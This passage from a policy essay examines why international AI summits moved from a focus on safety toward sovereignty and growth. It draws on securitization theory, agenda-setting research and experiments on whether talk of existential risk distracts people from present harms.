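Kyle still treated loss of control as a risk. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and he described the dangers as a threat to the British people and to the "sovereignty and stability" on which their way of life depends. He also wanted AI to end a decade of slow growth. Vance had presented safety as an obstacle to growth, but Kyle argued that growth required security because businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. Britain may also have wanted to please the new US administration by distancing itself from work on bias, but Kyle did not give that as a reason.

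### Did the safety agenda protect the countries in the lead?

The best argument for the change is that safety rules can protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Large companies can afford testing and reporting more easily than start-ups can. The countries with the leading laboratories also have most of the expertise needed to decide which models are dangerous, and they can use that judgement to restrict exports. Pouget warned in 2024 that other countries might accept security-focused rules in exchange for access to AI, even if the rules concentrated its development in a few places.

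In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced American chips. Neuillé notes that France was in the top tier, and Kratsios later complained that India had been in the second. An Indian official could reasonably have wondered whether the United States was trying to prevent dangerous AI or protect its own lead.

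Kratsios also made a version of the French commission's argument, saying that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and isolates developing countries. But he represented the United States, which has most of those companies, and the remedy he proposed, buying American technology, would do little to weaken their position.

The argument shows what safety rules can do, but not that the risks are small or that governments deliberately exaggerated them. The French critics had commercial interests too. France almost stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful models, and Pouget advised France to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies.

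Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* gives a different reason to welcome the change. Policymakers had used the vague term "AI safety" both to discuss practical problems such as cybersecurity and disinformation and to placate people who feared human extinction. On this view, dropping the term could make the practical problems easier to discuss. The Paris summit offers little support for this, since RUSI found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" there too.

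The best argument against the change is that no country can manage some of the risks alone. If a company abroad releases a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, a government gains little protection from having its own data centres. Competition makes this worse, because a country that slows down to test its models falls behind and is still exposed to everyone else's. RUSI considers such a race between the leading AI nations the most direct path to loss of control.

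The Paris summit gave little room to AI safety. RUSI reports that companies presented their safety frameworks at events participants had hastily arranged themselves in hotels around the city, and that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* expresses regret that the meeting became "a showcase of national technological ambitions".

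Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary, nevertheless advised against steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He expected that a meeting covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms together would produce watered-down results, and he preferred separate talks on the most severe risks.

### What caused the change?

The change began before the two events often said to have started it. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that alarmed investors. But South Korea had dropped "safety" from the name of its summit by May 2024, and Pouget reports that France had given frontier risks a lower priority by that July. Bouverot told the National Assembly that the organizers had chosen the titles of the Paris panels well before the January news.

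There is strong evidence that the hosts used their freedom to set the agenda. A member of the Paris steering committee writes in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that the French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier summits. A host can choose the name, the sessions and the first draft, but it cannot make other governments endorse the result, and the United States and Britain did not endorse France's. A host's freedom also does not explain why it wanted a different agenda.

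Worry about growth is the best-supported motive, because leaders stated it openly and, in France, long before Trump's return. Von der Leyen shared the worry, saying in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that earlier meetings had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was time to "accelerate Europe". According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Macron promised simpler European rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". But slow growth alone does not explain the change, since growth was also slow in Britain in 2023, when its government chose to hold a summit on catastrophic risks. The worry probably mattered more once the summits moved to countries that saw the safety agenda as somebody else's project.

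The change of government in Washington reinforced a shift already under way. The Biden administration had strongly supported the Bletchley agenda, and its successor attacked it. According to RUSI, The Times reported that the United States had demanded a Paris statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. If so, the demand had limited success. The published statement made sustainability a priority, and the UN endorsed it. It did omit existential risk, but the French organizers had shown little wish to include it. American pressure may have done more to shape the New Delhi declaration, which Washington endorsed, unlike the Paris statement, but that is conjecture.

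DeepSeek's release gave supporters of the new agenda a useful argument. Bouverot said it proved that open-source development offered newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete. In New Delhi, Macron cited it alongside Stargate, a $500 billion American investment project, as a sign that the field had begun to change. The release came too late to have prompted the Paris agenda, and there is no direct evidence that it changed the text of either declaration.

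The role of company lobbying is the hardest to judge. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "The biggest risk could be missing out". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift". These statements show that business liked the new direction, but they came too late to be evidence that business caused it.

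The evidence is better for French policy in general than for the summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* points out that a former French digital minister, Cédric O, co-founded Mistral, and Neuillé recalls the argument that the EU's AI Act could be lethal for the company. It is plausible that similar concerns influenced the summit, but neither source shows that Mistral asked for a different agenda. AI companies also did not all want the same thing. Adamson and Madhani report in *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Paris a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next summit to concentrate on AI's risks and economic effects, and on how democracies could keep their lead.

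## What changes when AI is presented as a threat to the state rather than to humanity?

Governments that talk about AI safety usually want to protect people everywhere, while governments that talk about AI sovereignty want to protect the state. Since the 1990s, scholars of international relations have studied how the choice of what to protect affects what governments do, many of them using securitization theory.

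### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the "Copenhagen School". According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), other scholars at the time wanted to treat poverty, human rights and the environment as security matters. Buzan and his co-authors feared that the word "security" would encourage governments to act outside normal legal and political limits, so they studied the effects of using it.

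A securitizing actor, usually a minister or somebody else with authority, starts the process by naming a referent object, the thing that needs protection and has a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry, an ecosystem or sovereignty itself. The actor then claims that something threatens the object's existence and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force. This is a "securitizing move", and it becomes a securitization only if the relevant audience, which may be the public, a parliament or other members of the elite, accepts the claim.

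The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can use words to act as well as to describe. Calling something a threat to national survival can change what a government may do about it, just as saying "I do" at a wedding makes someone a spouse. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with road accidents, which kill many more people each year. Governments handle road accidents through ordinary policy, but since September 2001 they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, but does not measure how dangerous it is.

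### Claims on behalf of humanity

The Copenhagen School originally expected most securitization to happen between states. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that states find it easy to present each other as threats, while it is difficult to find an audience for claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole world. Humanity, for example, has no parliament that could vote on a request for emergency powers.

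They nevertheless added a category, macrosecuritization, for claims that something bigger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity, must be protected. In a macrosecuritization, one overarching danger ties together many smaller security claims. During the Cold War, for example, governments presented local conflicts as parts of a worldwide struggle between communism and capitalism.

In his dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. His summary, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, attributes this mainly to rivalry between great powers. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. Their leaders can see a new danger as a threat to everyone, which calls for agreement, or as a contest that their own country must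 not lose. Sears argued that when leaders take the second view, they fear "the Other" more than the danger itself.

He thought three things determine which view wins: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the groups promoting each view have at home, and what political leaders personally believe about the threat.

Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher, also lists the dissertation's wider set of cases. The great powers agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter were existential threats that required extraordinary action. They did not reach this agreement in the cases of international control of atomic energy, climate change,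 a ban on nuclear weapons, AI or biodiversity loss.

The cases only partly support the conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons during the Cold War, so rivalry does not always prevent agreement. Sears could answer that agreement depends on whether leaders fear the weapon more than the rival. But he would then be using agreement between the great powers both to explain success and, in large part, to define it. A better test would establish how leaders described each danger before anyone knew the outcome. The AI case cannot settle the question either, because it is unfinished.

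Scholars also disagree about which cases count as successes. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was one, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He thinks Sears could also have counted the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success, since the two rivals cooperated on it. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argues that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has ever succeeded, although Sears counted proliferation and nuclear winter as successes. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two changes the pattern.

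The failures may have causes besides rivalry. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because of "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity. Sears's evidence makes it plausible that great powers struggle to protect everyone when they mainly fear each other, but it does not show that presenting a threat as national always has this effect.

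"Humanity" is not a neutral thing to protect either. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that powerful countries could pursue their own interests in its name. The French commission had a similar suspicion about American safety rules in 2024. Sears knew of the problem, and Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

### A different villain, remedy and partner

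At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm without saying it threatened one country more than another. Scientists were more direct in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, issued a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) treats the statement as a clear case of macrosecuritization, in which humanity is what needs protecting.

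The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would become extremely powerful. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wanted to protect the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China. In the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

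| Question | AI endangers people everywhere | AI endangers the state |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the villain? | A faulty system, or one that people misuse or cannot control | A foreign government or company |
| What is the remedy? | Shared testing, joint research and common limits | Domestic chips, models and data centres; export controls |
| Who has to help? | Every country that can build dangerous systems, including rivals | Allies and trusted suppliers |

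The division between allies and rivals is clearest from Washington. France worries that the United States, an ally, might cut off its access to technology, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models raised the same concern in Britain. A government worried about dependence may have more to fear from a friendly country that supplies its AI than from a hostile one that does not. It may also look for new partners, as Macron did in India.

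National measures can still protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. It could tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, or require AI developers to build in safeguards. It would be trying to protect its own citizens, but people elsewhere would be safer too. If the United States made its AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find those models harder to steal.

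The same may have been true of biological weapons, whose ban is one of the best examples of states protecting humanity. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the convention.

The benefits disappear when the main aim is to get ahead. Governments in a race have reasons to spend more, test less and give AI to their armed forces. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's most extreme case, a country attacks a rival's data centres before the rival can complete a decisive system. They conclude that whether AI is presented as a threat to the state or to humanity matters less than which danger officials have in mind and what they do about it.

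Plans for national AI capacity are harder to classify. A data centre built to keep hospitals running does little for people abroad but does not threaten them. But other governments may not know what else it is used for. This is the security dilemma, in which one state acts to protect itself, others cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, and their precautions leave everyone less secure.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

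Officials can describe a danger without asking for emergency powers. To account for this, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between threat-based securitization, risk-based securitization and ordinary politics, following 2024 research on climate adaptation by Mark Rhinard and colleagues.

Suppose a country buys all its AI chips from one foreign supplier. In threat-based securitization, officials say that a hostile government is about to cut off the supply and bring the country down. They use this claim to justify exceptional measures, such as secret decisions or emergency powers. In risk-based securitization, they say that relying on a single supplier makes serious harm possible, whether or not anyone intends it. They ask for precautions, such as a stockpile or a second supplier. In ordinary politics, the government weighs secure supply against other goods and may decide to spend the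 money on schools instead.

Both kinds of securitization have drawbacks. When officials invoke a threat, they can bypass normal decision-making and divert money from other needs. Talk of risk sounds milder but has no obvious end, because there is always another condition that might lead to harm. Hobson and Corry fear that governments could use distant risks to justify deeper security measures than anyone originally wanted. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads to global surveillance.

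Many AI safety rules don't require securitization. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they trained the models and what their tests found. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that similar duties are routine in the drug and aviation industries. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

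### What two studies of policy texts found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 "speech acts" from the United States, including government reports, statements by scientific organizations and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They used "security" most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135). They used "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

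Government documents used both the language of threat and the language of risk. In Biden's order, "regulation" made up 20.3 percent of all codings and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, "regulation" made up 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Scientific organizations mostly wrote about dangers to humanity, though Aschenbrenner was an exception.

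The code "catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". The code "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. In these texts, writers who described a catastrophe tended to discuss rules, while those who described an enemy tended to discuss military matters. This fits the idea that the remedy depends on who or what is presented as the threat, although the numbers are small.

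Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they were bound to find a lot of security language, and their results are weak evidence of how common it is. They suggest that an institution's mandate affects its language, which is plausible, since a commission on national security will naturally write about adversaries. They also considered whether the difference in language followed the change from Trump to Biden, but had too few documents to tell. One of Trump's executive orders emphasized protecting America's technological lead, while another was closer to the language of risk.

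Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each collection and recorded which words appeared in it together. To see which words had a special connection with "safety", they calculated normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

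P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

| Texts | Words closest to "safety" (score) |
|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China (*anquan*, safety or security) | stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23), rights or interests (0.23) |

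Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States treats it as a system whose performance can be improved, and China treats it as part of the infrastructure on which social order depends. A second measure, which scores words higher when they are linked with other well-connected words, is consistent with this conclusion. The highest-scoring terms were "conformity assessment" in the EU, "education" and "employment" in the United States, and generated content and its labelling in China.

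The American result is weak because the scores for "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to rest on one mention. A single mention of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and each of these words appears in exactly 15 windows in the American texts. For "robustness", 14 of those windows also contain "safety". "Harm" has a lower score but much more evidence behind it, since it appears in more than half the American windows that contain "safety". The European result is better supported, with "health" appearing in 975 windows, 715 of which contain "safety".

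Guo and Zhang also go too far when they say the differences between the three systems are too deep for technical adjustments to align them. Regulators can start from different concerns and still agree on a particular test. But Guo and Zhang's findings suggest that governments had less in common at Bletchley than their shared vocabulary implied, so their later move away from the word "safety" may have reduced agreement less than it seems.

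Neither study measures how a sovereignty frame affects policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed language in one country, and Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts describe how governance is supposed to work, which may differ from what officials do.

### Objections to the theory

Critics say the theory offers no clear test of success. Buzan and his co-authors require the audience to accept the claim, but specify only that it must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) discusses the proposal to use policy change as the test. This helps, but policies change by degrees, and governments may change them for other reasons.

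It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public but won a vote in Parliament. One response is to look for the "enabling audience", the people who can authorize the measure. For a national AI data centre, that would be a legislature or finance ministry, and the approval of delegates at a summit would matter much less.

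*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) objects that securitization theory concentrates on what leaders say at a particular moment. Photographs and television images can also persuade people that they are in danger, and officials can gradually create a sense of threat through routine work. Lene Hansen points out that the people in most danger may be unable to speak about it safely. A theory built on speeches by the powerful will miss them, just as an AI summit may miss the people whom a government watches with facial recognition.

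The founders have answered some of this. Wæver originally treated the utterance itself as the act, but the 1998 book gave the audience a larger role. He later accepted that the concept needed "a better definition and probably differentiation". McDonald thinks the two ideas still conflict, because a speech cannot create a security issue by itself if an audience must first agree.

Other researchers have extended securitization theory to cover practices as well as speech. Balzacq and colleagues describe studies of how EU databases bring migration and policing under the control of security professionals, and how ordinary laws create waiting zones in airports. In AI policy, an export licence can similarly give security officials control over a chip sale without any speech about survival, and the June 2026 order reached Anthropic as a letter. The wider approach describes such cases better, but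 it makes it harder to say what does not count as securitization.

### Are sovereignty claims security claims?

A claim about AI sovereignty can fit the theory exactly, because sovereignty can be the thing a government says it must save. For example, a minister might say that foreign control of AI will end the country's independence and demand emergency powers to stop it. The French senator who warned of a "digital colony" came close to making the first claim, but she was presenting a parliamentary report, which is an ordinary way to influence policy.

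Most claims made around the summits are further from describing an emergency. India's plans for its public services and the American offer to sell technology both depend on money, skills and suppliers, which governments can seek through normal budgets and contracts. A plan for a backup supplier is closer to risk-based securitization, because it guards against harm that may never come.

Two of the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied belonged to ordinary politics. In one, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, spoke at a 2024 event on AI and sustainable development without mentioning an enemy or anything that needed protection. The New Delhi declaration is similar, since it emphasizes access and doesn't mention risk. The Bletchley declaration was closer to risk-based securitization, because governments warned of catastrophe but proposed research and national policies rather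 than emergency powers. The summit texts therefore moved mainly from risk to ordinary politics, and only slightly from protecting humanity to protecting the state.

Securitization scholars would disagree about whether to welcome this. Wæver generally prefers "desecuritization", the removal of issues from the security agenda, because it allows more open debate. Critics reply that some dangers, such as climate change, are serious enough to justify the language of security. *Transformative securitization*, Holm and Dreyer's study of Danish and Norwegian responses to COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine, found that such language could strengthen the executive in some cases and encourage democratic participation in others. Treating AI as an ordinary political issue gives poorer countries a chance to discuss the price of computing power, but it also lets governments weigh the risk of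 losing control of AI against economic growth, or ignore that risk.

Sears's argument therefore explains only part of the change at the summits. It fits the competition between the United States and China, where each government has reason to fear the other's progress, but it fits less well in a country that wants a model in its own language and is not trying to defeat anyone. If officials there stop working on loss of control, the more likely reason is that they are using their limited time for something else.

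## How does a frame decide which risks reach the agenda?

Governments hear about far more problems than they can work on. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems get policymakers' attention. Political scientists have studied it since at least the early 1960s, mostly in American domestic politics. Their work helps explain how a risk can lose attention even though nobody has concluded that it has become smaller.

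### Attention is scarce

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that policymakers seldom lack information. Agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics send them more than they can use, so the hard part is deciding what to set aside. Each problem they take up uses "precious agenda space". This creates a "crowding effect", in which a warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may lead to nothing in a busy one. Governments therefore don't respond to dangers in proportion to their size. They can also overreact to weak evidence, as the Bush administration did when it attacked Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction.

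Policymakers also ignore parts of a problem they are already working on. In the 1950s Americans associated nuclear power with progress, but by the 1960s many associated it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists often know about such concerns long before anyone in power takes them seriously. Similarly, an official who thinks about AI mainly in terms of foreign suppliers may have heard of the risk of losing control of AI systems but give it no weight.

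Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, point out that communities of experts, each working in its own field, can together deal with thousands of issues at once, while a president or legislature can handle only a few at a time. Heads of government at a summit face the same limit. Engineers can therefore go on testing AI models for years after leaders have moved on to data centres, although they may find it harder to get new money or new laws.

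### Problems need solutions and a political opening

Attention alone rarely changes policy. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that people recognize, solutions that experts have worked out, and politics. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that his framework is meant for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It builds on the older "garbage can" theory, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes as the idea that problems, solutions, people and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

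A major change requires the three streams to meet during a "window of opportunity", when policymakers are paying attention to a problem, have a workable solution and have a motive to choose it. Most of these windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that solutions may have to be ready in advance, because policymakers often turn to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch.

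Sovereignty has an advantage here because a government that fears dependence on foreign AI can announce a data centre with a price and an opening date, and companies are eager to sell it one. For loss of control, governments can fund research and testing but cannot buy a finished solution. This difference may help explain why investment announcements suited the later summits so well, though it is only a plausible reading, since three streams are easy to find once the outcome is known.

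A focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws attention to a problem, can create an opportunity for policy change. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand, which may collapse after a single blow or after many small grains have built up. Their example is American crime policy in the late 1960s, when crime was rising and many cities had riots. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all increased at about the same time, and the researchers cannot say which came first because each reinforced the others. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

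People can also draw different lessons from the same event. Officials in Washington saw the US order of June 2026 as an issue of misuse, while worried customers in Britain saw it as an issue of dependence. Even when a risk reaches the agenda, a new policy may not follow, because opponents can still weaken a reform when decisions are made.

### A new image can bring in new ministries

A policy venue is an institution or meeting with authority to decide on an issue. Baumgartner and colleagues use the term "policy monopoly" for one group of specialists and agencies dominating a venue for years. A policy monopoly depends on a simple, attractive image of the policy, such as nuclear power as progress. The monopoly over nuclear policy began to collapse when opponents drew attention to the dangers of nuclear power.

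A new image of an issue makes other people feel entitled to take part. They may rewrite the rules and set up new institutions, which often remain after the public has lost interest. People who lose in one venue also look for another where they have a better chance, which is called venue-shopping. Venues differ in their language, their participants and what they can do, so the choice of venue affects which policy is chosen.

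Suppose a government has made a safety institute responsible for AI, and the prime minister then starts describing AI as national infrastructure, like the electricity grid. The industry ministry now has a good claim to a role, because it already deals with power supplies and industrial sites. The trade ministry negotiates access to foreign chips, and the defence ministry asks whether the armed forces can depend on those chips.

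The safety institute and the industry ministry judge success differently. The institute used to report how many models it had tested and what faults it had found. The ministry reports megawatts, private investment and jobs, and spends its budget on buildings and equipment. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers ask its officials for meetings. Loss of control can drop out of the discussion because nobody involved has the job of reporting on it, even if nobody has decided that it is unimportant.

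American research supports the first and last steps of this chain better than the middle. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies three prominent frames for AI policy in the United States, economic, geopolitical and ethical, and finds that people promote them strategically to influence policymakers. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation based partly on federal policy documents, finds that social and ethical questions received considerable attention, but that policymakers often treated them superficially, as part of a larger concern with innovation and competition between countries.

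| Link in the chain | Documented for AI | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders present AI as something the nation must control | French, Indian and American officials all did so around the summits | That this caused the later steps |
| Other ministries become involved | US export and development agencies had a part in the American offer in New Delhi | That they take decisions away from safety institutes |
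| Measures of success change | Macron announced billions of euros in investment, and India set a target for graphics processors | That officials neglect risks these figures leave out |
| Budgets and lobbyists change | Companies sell "sovereign" products to governments | That a change of ministry gives these companies more influence |
| Some risks receive less serious attention | US policymakers partly folded ethical questions into economic and geopolitical ones | That a change of venue was the reason |

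The second link matters most because the later ones depend on it. A trade ministry can join the discussion while the safety institute keeps its staff, its budget and its access to AI companies. The shift may even help with some dangers. A defence ministry, for example, has its own reasons to pay for protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but less reason to ask whether a hospital's chatbot works in a minority language.

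### Power can keep an issue off the agenda

Agenda-setting is also a matter of power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized researchers who looked for power only where somebody made a decision. They argued that powerful people can also limit decisions to "safe" issues, those that do not threaten existing arrangements, and called this "nondecision-making".

Bachrach and Baratz take their example from a study of Springdale, a small American town. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town and that it traditionally decided everything unanimously. Nobody had voted against them, so Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from a decision not to act, in which an issue comes up and somebody rejects it.

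A nondecision leaves no vote or minutes, but researchers can still look for grievances that people have not raised and for the rules or habits that discourage them from speaking up. AI summits share one such habit with Springdale, the need for agreement. Governments have to agree on the wording of a declaration, so a delegation that expects others to object to a sentence about risk may never propose it.

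Bachrach and Baratz also describe the "rule of anticipated reactions", under which a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. The president seems powerful because every bill succeeds. A summit host who writes only what the United States will accept may look equally successful. This could explain why the New Delhi declaration does not mention risk, but showing it would require early drafts or delegates' accounts. The Paris summit is a clearer case of an open decision, because the French government did not hide its choice to move away from safety.

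The safety agenda also left some issues out. Most of the countries that feared exclusion from AI had no part in the Bletchley agreement on model testing or the leaders' declaration in Seoul, so leaders were less likely to have to address their concerns.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Before the Bletchley summit, critics worried that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords made a similar point about policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

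Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 members of the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing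 different outcomes. In the second, they separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested.

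| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

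Stories about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, the stories also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. This fits *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, which argues that concerns about AI usually go together. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harm than existential harm.

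The 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm is the result that best supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The findings are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on the public, but they do not rule out a small one. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

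Extinction may not be a very effective message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health problems. They wanted to find ways to mobilize the public, so their results show more about what catches people's attention than about how people compare risks.

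### What catches a legislator's attention?

Legislators may respond differently from the public, because they have staff, party loyalties and many other demands on their time. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message offered a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

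*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment that measured engagement by counting how many legislators clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and stories increased it by 34 percent, so stories worked at least as well as expert information. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

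Legislators of both parties were as interested in the emails about ethics as in those about economics. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. If concern about people's rights later disappears from AI policy, the cause may therefore be something that happens after legislators open the emails, and is unlikely to be a lack of interest in the subject.

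However, a click is weak evidence of how someone will vote, and percentage increases can look large when few people respond to the control message. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when AI policy in the United States still seemed bipartisan. Later events raised the question of whether the bipartisanship would last, so Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators for *How new issues become polarized*. A message that appealed to both parties then might now appeal to only one.

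### Why a summit is different from a survey

Organizers of a two-day summit have a fixed number of hours and speakers, so giving more time to jobs leaves less for biological weapons. People answering a survey don't face that limit and can rate every danger nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi show in their experiments that worry can grow. They also asked some participants to rank outcomes, but they based their main conclusion on separate ratings, which do not force anyone to choose.

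Delegates also arrive with instructions, so a minister who finds a speech about loss of control convincing may still have no authority to add a sentence on it, especially if officials settled most of the text weeks before. The people who set the programme can therefore have more influence than those who attend. Public opinion may not offset this, since *Setting the Agenda for AI* found that the public does not seem to play a key role in American AI policy.

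*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions, funding and regulators an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Conversely, talk of growth could hide catastrophic risks, but no experiment on the public has tested this.

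Summits are less rigid than this comparison suggests, because organizers can hold sessions in parallel. India's summit, for example, had a working group on safe and trusted AI. Competition is strongest for the leaders' time and for the few points on which all governments can agree.

### Crowding out, relabelling and adding

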